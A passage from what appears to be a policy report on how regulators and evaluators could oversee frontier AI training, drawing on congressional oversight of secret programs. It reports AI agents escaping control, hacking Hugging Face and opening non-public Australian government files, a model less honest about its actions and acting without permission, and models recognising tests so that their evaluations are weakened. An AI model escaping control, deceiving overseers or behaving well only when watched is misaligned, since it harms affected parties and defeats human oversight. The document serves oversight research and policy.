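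All of these state disclosures are the company's own account. Illinois's SB 315 will add audits, but not until 2028.

California has already tried to get more information by subpoena. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents in detail and answered the subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

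These are one side's allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major AI laboratory had encountered the problem (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The figure of 80 also doesn't show how serious the incidents were, since it could include 80 break-ins, or a few break-ins and many brief connections to the internet. Bonta needs the withheld details to tell the difference. He based the suit on unfair competition and public nuisance, so a court may be able to order disclosures that SB 53 does not require.

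### Access by invitation

Some companies have shown outsiders far more than these laws require. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before release under voluntary agreements. It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so a company can end the arrangement.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had several such invitations. In February and March 2026 it assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers who cannot see a deleted passage can therefore at least learn whether METR thought it mattered.

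After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit to investigate. They had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The three investigators had at most 18 working days between them, so even with complete access they could not have read most of the evidence themselves.

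In September 2026 the companies promised more lasting outside evaluation. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside it with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that nobody can enforce in court. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, its signatories are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC notes that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, what they could see and whom they would report to.

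A company could satisfy that wording with either a thorough investigation or a week of supervised interviews. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the day after the signing, warned that the idea might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little effect on decisions.

#### Anthropic and OpenAI since October

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results. It had already chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business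 with the company they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose than METR if a report angers Anthropic.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI has agreed to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
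| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; separately, OpenAI's monitoring | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | A handful of models, selected tests, and documents supporting its safety cases |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

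A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Transluce can question the company's reasons as well as its results by checking the tests behind these arguments.

According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months and far more than the METR team had in the summer. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Mowshowitz calls the four organizations good choices and credits OpenAI for inviting them voluntarily.

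But he also argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* confirms this for its own agreement, calling it "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests. Apollo may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of a report by the broadcaster NPR. In the report, Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety group, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

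Internal messages help an assessor because she can otherwise ask only about what she already knows. An employee's complaint about a faulty monitor, for example, might lead her to records she would never have requested. Formal descriptions can leave out a lot, as those from the NSA's lawyers did when nobody outside the agency could compare them with what the staff were doing.

#### Who can hold back a finding?

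OpenAI has limited publication as well as access:

- **Redactions.** OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. It has a similar right over Transluce's report.
- **Conversations.** Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
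- **Unreleased models.** Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. The unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- **Timing.** OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

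Each of these rules has a defensible purpose. Nobody should publish an unpatched security flaw, and an employee may be mistaken. The ban on discussing internal models is harder to justify, because experimental models carried out the Hugging Face attack. An assessor who found a serious fault in such a model could tell only OpenAI and its board.

Apollo and Transluce have negotiated the right to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, and Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The assessors can therefore make a refusal public, which members of Congress who received restricted briefings often could not do. Readers still won't know what the missing evidence contained, but they can treat a favorable conclusion with more caution if OpenAI refused several requests for evidence.

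Employees might also hesitate to talk. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and no public evidence shows who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not mention outside evaluators.

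By early December, these arrangements had produced more agreements than findings. Transluce's six weeks of work were due to begin that month and last into January 2027. Apollo's four months of work would run into the spring if its team started promptly. METR had already begun its work at Anthropic. It is too early to judge whether any of them will find a problem the company had missed, or publish one the company would have preferred to keep quiet.

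### How long Australia waited

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. The government therefore heard 72 to 101 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on the exact dates in June and August.

During those weeks the government could not check what else the agent had reached, change its own passwords or warn anyone whose information was in the files. It also could not ask OpenAI about the incident, because it had no reason to think there had been one.

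California's SB 53 has a 15-day limit, which would have required faster notice unless OpenAI learned of the incident on or after August 26. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired well before September 10 even if OpenAI had learned of the incident on the last day of August. But New York's law was not yet in force, and both laws require companies to report to a state office, which doesn't directly help a government across the Pacific. The incident also might not have been reportable under California's definition.

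ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* places Australia's experience among a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. On September 16, six days after telling Australia, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents, promising to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain."

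A faster disclosure rule can shorten only the delay after a company learns of an incident. OpenAI took at least a month to discover what its agent had done in Australia. In the Hugging Face case, by its own account, it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when the victim told it. Virkkunen said in November that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If Australia had asked OpenAI in July for a list of every incident it knew of, an honest list would not have included the Australian portal.

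## Would the same methods work on companies' AI training?

Regulators could try each of Congress's methods on an AI company. But they do not approve the company's budget, so for a budget review they would have to examine what a training run physically uses, mainly time on specialized chips and the electricity to run them.

### Counting computation instead of dollars

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

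That is enough for one run at three times California's threshold, or for 31 runs at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5. The company in the example could have trained fourteen models like GPT-4 or four like GPT-5. It could also have used the chips only to answer customers' questions.

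The total does rule out some training runs. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take these chips more than nine months, so the company cannot have completed one on them in 90 days. Similarly, the 1944 total for "Expediting Production" limited what the Army could have spent from that account on a bomb, without revealing that there was one.

A regulator need not take the company's word for these figures, because other businesses keep records that bear on them.

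| Account | Who else has records | What they can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers and sellers | The most computing the company could do | Whether the chips are running |
| Electricity | The power supplier | Whether a large site is active | Whether it is training models or serving customers |
| Cloud computing | The firm that rents out the chips | How much computing a customer used, and probably for what type of work | The training data and the purpose |

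If each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, an invented figure, the site in the example draws 140 megawatts. Rahman argues that data centers of the size used for leading models are too large to hide from satellites or anyone monitoring the power grid.

Cloud records are the most informative. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing data and basic technical measurements would probably let a cloud provider distinguish training from other work and add up the computing involved. It compares providers to banks, which must identify their customers and keep records to help the authorities catch money launderers. But without access to a customer's code and data, a provider could not tell what data the customer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

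Regulators have an advantage over the overseers of secret programs because a legislature could order cloud providers to report directly to a regulator. The Pentagon, by contrast, forbids its contractors to give program material to Congress without approval. Bollinger and colleagues found that the firms best able to observe AI agents' activity are not the ones now watching for safety risks, and recommended formal arrangements for sharing the data.

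The cloud provider may not be neutral, though. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud firms or in partnership with them. If a developer owns its data centers, the regulator has to rely more on chip sellers and power suppliers. Their main example was a set of American rules under a 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. That order ended in January 2025.

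### What a modest total can hide

Developers need less computing each year to get the same result. Rahman uses an estimate that the efficiency of the first stage of training triples every year. At that rate, a model that takes slightly more than 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a third as many next year, and would fall below the EU's threshold in a little over two years. An equally capable model would then be below both the EU's and California's thresholds. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, that model was already below California's.

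The later stages of training are harder to detect from the total amount of computing. Reinforcement learning usually takes less computing than the first stage, but it can greatly change what a model does. A company can also use it on the same base model several times. When OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it hoped to use the same base for further reinforcement learning, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A regulator who counted only very large runs might count one run when the company had made several quite different models.

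Research can take even less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new techniques behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips, or around 10²¹ operations. The 100,000 chips in the example would do that many operations in 25 seconds. Like the CIA's Operation CHAOS, such work is too small to notice in the accounts. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers often need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

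A company that wanted to avoid the count could also divide a training run among many small sites. Rahman's simulations suggest that a run divided this way could exceed every threshold now in law, though at a higher cost that makes it unattractive at present. The evidence for very large runs is thin, because the biggest published run with the main method he studied reached only about 5 percent of the EU's threshold. Dividing a run is also less efficient, so it takes more chips in total. A registry of chip owners could therefore expose an operation that a search for large buildings would miss.

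OpenAI has proposed measuring what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants to base limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. A capable model would still score well on this measure if efficiency gains let a company train it with less computing. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

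### Proving a number without showing the run

A company may be willing to tell a regulator how much computing it used, but not to hand over records that reveal how it trains its models. New kinds of chip might allow it to prove the total without the records. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss several designs. A simple one might work as follows:

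1. The manufacturer builds a meter and a secret digital key into each chip. The meter can only count upward, so nobody can wind it back.
2. The meter counts the chip's operations during training.
3. The chip uses its key to sign the final count. The regulator can then check that the number came from a genuine chip and that nobody has altered it.
4. The regulator adds up the counts and compares the total with the company's report.

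The regulator would learn the total without seeing any code, training data or weights. If the company in the example said its largest run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it would also have to account for the other 2.2 × 10²⁶. Chips that could prove which other chips they were connected to would help here by showing whether all 100,000 had worked together or in separate groups.

A regulator could also check roughly where a chip is without learning anything about the chip's work. Rahman describes a method in which a computer at a known place sends a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, because the signal can't travel there and back faster than light.

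Most of this is still at the research stage. Chip owners have physical access to their chips and may try to tamper with them, and O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against well-funded attackers an unsolved problem. A badly designed meter could leak trade secrets. Changes to chips take a long time to reach mass production, and companies would still have many older chips without meters. A regulator would also need a reliable registry of chips, because even a perfect meter is no use on a chip the company has not declared.

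Software might provide something similar sooner. Scher suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only violations to inspectors, such as the use of a banned training method. The inspectors would have to make sure the system had read all the relevant code, was good at the task, and had not been tricked. Scher's catalog lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, some of which are not ready to use.

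These methods can confirm that a company used a certain number of chips, or perhaps that it trained on certain data, but not that the resulting model is safe. To confirm that, a regulator would need the company's reasons for believing the model is safe and some way to test those reasons.

### A safety case before the run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, which have used them to argue that a system is acceptably safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers also use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, and development includes training.

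OpenAI's commitments under existing law are narrower than this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its released models and some risks from internal use. On September 28, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

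Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. The document must explain how the company will avoid rewarding bad behavior, contain the model and detect misconduct. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety, and either the head of research or a vice president.

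| | Covert action finding | Pentagon's program report | OpenAI's proposed safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | The president | The secretary of defense | The senior leader in charge of the run |
| Who can judge it | Intelligence committees, or sometimes only the Gang of Eight | Defense committees | Company leaders, with access for a board committee and auditors |
| What a critic can test | The stated purpose, if other evidence is available | Costs and milestones | Evidence about training, containment and monitoring |
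| What an objection can do | Persuade the president, or lead Congress to cut later funding | Lead Congress to withhold money | Stop the run, if it comes from a leader with a veto |

This procedure is in some ways stronger than the one for covert action. A finding does not have to include evidence that the operation will work, or a dissent from someone who thinks it will not. If the CIA had given Congress a written dissent on the Bay of Pigs, the members who questioned Allen Dulles could have checked his answer against it.

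But OpenAI's own executives hold all of its vetoes, whereas a finding at least goes to another branch of government. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI reported that it had begun using safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving to each new stage. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

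The company can also change who does the internal checking. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had divided the team's work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for each type of risk reported to the head of safety. Even by OpenAI's account, the people assessing the risks work for executives who could reorganize them.

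An executive who uses the veto may cost the company a lot of money. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for two weeks. The company could recover some of that by using the chips for other work, but it might also fall behind its competitors.

OpenAI has nevertheless stopped training at times. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also accepted monitoring that would add an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models covered. This is good evidence that OpenAI will accept substantial delays and extra computing after a public and embarrassing attack, but weaker evidence that an executive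 would veto a run because a colleague's report predicted trouble.

Independent assessors may eventually judge companies' AI training. OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory testing standards and independent assessments, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. California's governor had just signed two laws that set up a framework for outside evaluation and audits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. A later OpenAI proposal, which InfoCom reported on December 1, would have companies prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each capability limit. It did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments might play.

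A safety case written before a training run cannot include its results, so the predictions in the safety case matter most. For example, a company might predict that, a quarter of the way through training, the model will try to leave its test environment in fewer than one task in 10,000. An evaluator with a copy of the model from that stage could give it 30,000 tasks. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the evaluator would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. The company and the regulator could agree in advance to stop the run if the prediction failed.

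OpenAI's September guidelines cover only some of what a regulator would want to review. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply to reinforcement learning and not to the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company. The guidelines do recommend storing records of agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter later. The destruction of the CIA's interrogation tapes showed how much this would help an outside investigator.

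### Could a few regulators act on what they learn?

A company that will not open its records to a whole agency might show them to a few regulators or evaluators. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is already a form of restricted access, and it solves some of the problems that Senator Rockefeller had. Apollo is sending a team of specialists with the tools to run its own tests. It also has specific claims to check. Mowshowitz lists four of them:

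- Training did not encourage models to work covertly against the company's safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke such behavior.
- No model has attempted it during internal use.
- The company could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A single well-documented example could disprove any of these claims. The members of Congress who heard about the NSA's surveillance program had no such list and could not run a test.

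But Apollo cannot order OpenAI to stop a training run. The EU's AI Office could restrict a model once the AI Act applies to it, but its staff do not work inside the company. Different organizations hold the knowledge and the power, much as Congress divides them between its intelligence and appropriations committees.

A legislature could combine knowledge with authority by placing government inspectors inside AI companies. Scher points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI inspector would need the right to bring in lawyers and technical staff, a written record of any objection, and a quick way to reach an official who could halt training. Without these, the company could later claim that the government had known about a problem and accepted it, as the Bush administration claimed about Congress.

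Inspectors on site would also hear about problems sooner. Under OpenAI's rules, as Help Net Security describes them, staff should pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. A regulator briefed every three months might not hear about that alert until 90 days later. An inspector could see it the same day and ask why staff had or hadn't paused the activity.

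Companies would worry about leaks. At the invented leak rate used earlier, telling ten inspectors a training secret that 50 employees already know would raise the chance of disclosure from 4.9 to 5.8 percent. A greater risk may be that an inspector later joins a competitor, so the law might require a waiting period. Both risks seem manageable if the inspectors work on the company's premises and cannot take away copies of the model.

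### How a company differs from a secret program

The regulator's biggest disadvantage is that it does not fund the training. Congress can refuse money for a secret program without proving that anyone broke the law. A company raises its own money, so a regulator usually has to find a violation or show that one of its specific powers applies, and the company can challenge the decision in court.

Control over chips could come closest to an appropriation. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that work only with a valid license, which a regulator could refuse to renew until it received an adequate safety case. Heim and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which cloud providers cut off customers who break the rules. Either arrangement would let a government shut down a lawful business by mistake or for political reasons. O'Gara and colleagues suggest licensing only where the risks justify it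 or for less trusted parties.

AI development also moves too fast for annual reports. Rahman uses a formula for the longest that a training run is worth continuing. Hardware, software and budgets all improve, so a company that trains for too long will fall behind a rival that starts later with better resources. If *g*ₕ, *g*ₛ and *g*ᵢ are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, the limit is

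*T* = 1/(*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ).

By Rahman's figures, hardware efficiency grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, software efficiency by 3 and spending by 3.5. The natural logarithms of these factors give continuous rates of about 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which sum to 2.66, so *T* is about 0.38 years, or four and a half months. A company could finish two such runs between one annual report and the next. Less than a month after OpenAI began to release one version of its model, it decided against releasing the next, GPT-6.1 Astra. Regulators would do better to require a report before each major run and at agreed stages during it. This is closer to the 30-day notice for a new special access program than to the Pentagon's yearly report.

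A harder problem is that the company may not know how its own model behaves. Groves knew what the Manhattan Project was for, and the CIA's staff knew what they were doing to detainees. An overseer who got the whole truth from them would have learned the most important facts. But OpenAI learned only through testing that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. Without tests for these faults, even a complete and honest disclosure would have omitted them.

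Some secret programs had a milder version of this problem. Nobody at the NSA fully understood its telephone records system, and the scientists at Los Alamos could not be sure their bomb would work. But the NSA's engineers could find their mistakes by inspecting the system, and one test explosion in New Mexico showed that the plutonium design worked. A developer can inspect every number in a model and still not know how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

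An AI regulator can have powers that overseers of secret programs often lacked. A company can dispute a demand for its records, as OpenAI has in California, but it cannot classify them to keep them from a regulator or a court. The regulator also does not need a clearance from the company it is investigating.

Outsiders can also raise more alarms about a company than about a secret program. Once the company releases a model, its customers can report what the model does. Bollinger and colleagues rate the conversations that customers post online as one of the most practical sources of evidence. But customers can't report on a model while the company uses it only internally.

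The regulator's most valuable advantage may be that it can test the model itself. Evaluators can give an identical copy of a model thousands of tasks and change one detail at a time, whereas nobody could rerun the Bay of Pigs invasion to see whether Dulles's prediction was reasonable. They may discover something the company does not know and therefore could not disclose under any rule.

Testing is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track this and set limits beyond which a run may not continue. In the earlier example, 30,000 tasks gave a 95 percent chance of catching a model that tries to escape once in 10,000 tasks. If the model recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in them, only 3,000 tasks count, and the chance falls to 26 percent. Evaluators could make their tests harder to recognize by basing them on real work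 the model has done inside the company, but they would need the company's internal records.

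## What if the AI program is itself a government secret?

Unlike a company, a government agency that trains or uses AI can classify its records. Its overseers then face the same limits on access as overseers of any other secret program, and the agency itself may not know some of what they want to learn.

The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this problem a "double black box". *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security article that introduces her 2025 book, describes the first box as the secrecy around national security decisions. The second is an AI model whose users, and even programmers, generally cannot tell why it made a particular recommendation.

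### One airstrike, four questions

Deeks wants overseers to be able to tell whether secret decisions are lawful and effective, who is responsible for them, and why officials made them. She argues that AI makes all of this harder. One of her examples is the AI tools the Pentagon already uses to search thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity and possible targets. In a hypothetical case, such a tool marks a truck as hostile, an officer approves a strike, and the truck turns out to be carrying farm workers.

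Whether the strike was lawful depends partly on whether the officer had good reason to trust the tool. A lawyer would want to know whether its training data included trucks like this one. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, notes that government lawyers will struggle to trace such data, especially when a contractor trained the tool.

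A tool's effectiveness is easy to misjudge even with correct figures. Suppose 20 of 10,000 vehicles are hostile, and the tool flags 18 of them along with about 100 harmless ones. An official could truthfully tell Congress that the tool classifies 99 percent of vehicles correctly, even though only about 15 percent of the vehicles it flags are hostile. A legislator would have to know to ask for the second figure.

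Responsibility is just as hard to settle. The officer can blame the tool, the agency can blame the contractor, and the contractor can blame the officer for relying on the tool. If a committee asks for reasons, the officer may have little to offer except that the tool raised a flag. Congress might not even learn that AI played a part, and Deeks expects this to leave legislators unsure which incidents to investigate.

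According to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*, the law professor Martin Lederman asked whether AI, if it is generally accurate, differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. The question is fair, since nobody can directly inspect an informant's reasoning either. An overseer could at least test the model, for example on 10,000 old video clips, but the agency decides who may run the test.

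### What Deeks would change

Deeks's main proposal is a statute on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action law. In a 2026 lecture, she suggested that the statute require the president to approve high-risk uses (Handrinos 2026, *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*). She prefers procedures like this because legislators can agree on them more easily than on what AI may do. Her book does include one outright ban, on AI in nuclear command and control.

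If Congress can't agree on a full statute, Deeks says it should at least require regular reports on national security AI. She also proposes a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff and a national security subcommittee. This would help with the lack of expertise Zegart found on the intelligence committees. But the new committee could become another body that understands programs without controlling their funding.

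Inside the executive branch, she would have several agencies review high-risk tools together, as Presidents Obama and Biden had agencies do for targeted killings. Government lawyers would join early, while officials could still reject a tool or change its training data. Outside the executive branch, she hopes for pressure from allies and companies. Allies who fight alongside American forces may see some of the American tools and can refuse to cooperate. Companies know how they trained the models they sell.

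Patel supports many of these ideas but doubts that the covert action model fits. A finding approves a distinct operation, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield command may run continuously. Congress could not read a notice for every image such a system analyzed, and a single notice that the Army "uses AI to analyze images" would be useless. Congress would need criteria for what agencies must report, and Patel asks whether members and their staff have the expertise to evaluate the reports. One workable rule might require notice whenever an agency gives a model a new kind of task, replaces the model, or removes a step at which a person approves its decisions.

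Lederman was more pessimistic about internal review. He said that under the Trump administration, intelligence staff must give the president the intelligence he wants "or be fired", which would stop government lawyers from acting as a check. Another panelist, Alan Rozenshtein, warned that a president could use AI to monitor whether employees throughout the executive branch were following his priorities. Such monitoring might also identify employees preparing to complain to Congress.

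Patel doubts that companies will restrain the government, since many of them promote military AI, and Deeks herself has become more pessimistic about them. A dispute in 2026 gives some evidence for and against this view. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The public learned something from the refusal about what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, but the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and sought the same freedom from other vendors.

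### What Congress had a right to hear by late 2026

Deeks's statute was still a proposal in late 2026. The laws most likely to bring a secret AI program to Congress's attention did not mention AI, so whether Congress would learn of such a program depended mainly on its type.

| Kind of secret AI work | Who in Congress should hear about it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access program | Defense committees, 30 days before it starts | If the secretary waives normal reporting, only senior members and a few staff |
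| Intelligence agency program | Both intelligence committees | Agencies sometimes brief only the Gang of Four |
| Covert action that uses AI | Both intelligence committees | The president may tell only the Gang of Eight, and the finding need not mention AI |
| Secret program run from the White House | The four party leaders, before it spends money | The law does not define a briefing |
| Ordinary classified Pentagon contract | Defense committees, through the budget | It may be part of a larger budget line |

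None of these rules requires a report just because a model has become more capable. If the Pentagon notified the defense committees of a program to "improve image analysis", and its engineers later discovered that the model was also good at breaking into computers, the original notice would still be accurate.

Presidential policy has added some internal checks but has not lasted long. In October 2024 President Biden ordered agencies to list their high-impact national security AI systems every year. Their AI oversight staff also had to report annually to agency heads and publish as much of those reports as possible. On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinded Biden's memorandum and ordered new rules for AI in national security systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to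 Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Those rules could restore the lists that Biden's order required.

Trump's memorandum makes agency leaders and military commanders accountable for AI. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, which gives companies a strong reason not to repeat Anthropic's refusal. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, is more favorable. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, though he questions whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Both men want Congress to stay involved, and Nguyen,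 formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants it to turn the memorandum's main safeguards into law.

Bills under discussion in 2026 would have gone part of the way:

- The House passed a defense bill on July 22 that would create a program to track and fix AI incidents across the Pentagon, including those during development and testing (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).
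- The House intelligence committee approved a bill that would forbid intelligence agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees (ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*).

In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's defense bill with a Senate committee's version. The full Senate had not yet passed its own bill.

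### Is there already a secret training program?

No public evidence shows that the US government has trained a leading AI model in secret. Nguyen, a former official, describes the government as a customer for technology it "cannot replicate". He was well placed to know, but he might not have heard of an unacknowledged program, and would have to keep it secret if he had.

Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 as a task force that will coordinate policy and report within 120 days, and says it will not act as a research laboratory. So it doesn't seem to be a secret AI program, even though Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of it.

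Cost is another clue. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, estimate that a project on the Manhattan Project's scale would now cost about $100 billion a year. That is more than the National Intelligence Program received in fiscal year 2024, so it would be very hard to hide there. A single training run would be much easier to hide. At the hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour used earlier, running 100,000 chips for 90 days would cost $432 million, or about 0.6 percent of the National Intelligence Program's 2024 budget. An agency that bought a finished model and trained it further on secret data might spend far less.

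### Proposals for a national AI project

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Chessen and Martell would rather copy the Apollo program, which landed astronauts on the Moon at a similar relative cost and mostly in public view. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power, increase public suspicion of AI, and encourage a militarized race with China. An open project would also be much easier for Congress to oversee. But it would still need some secrets, because Chessen and Martell want to protect expensive models from theft.

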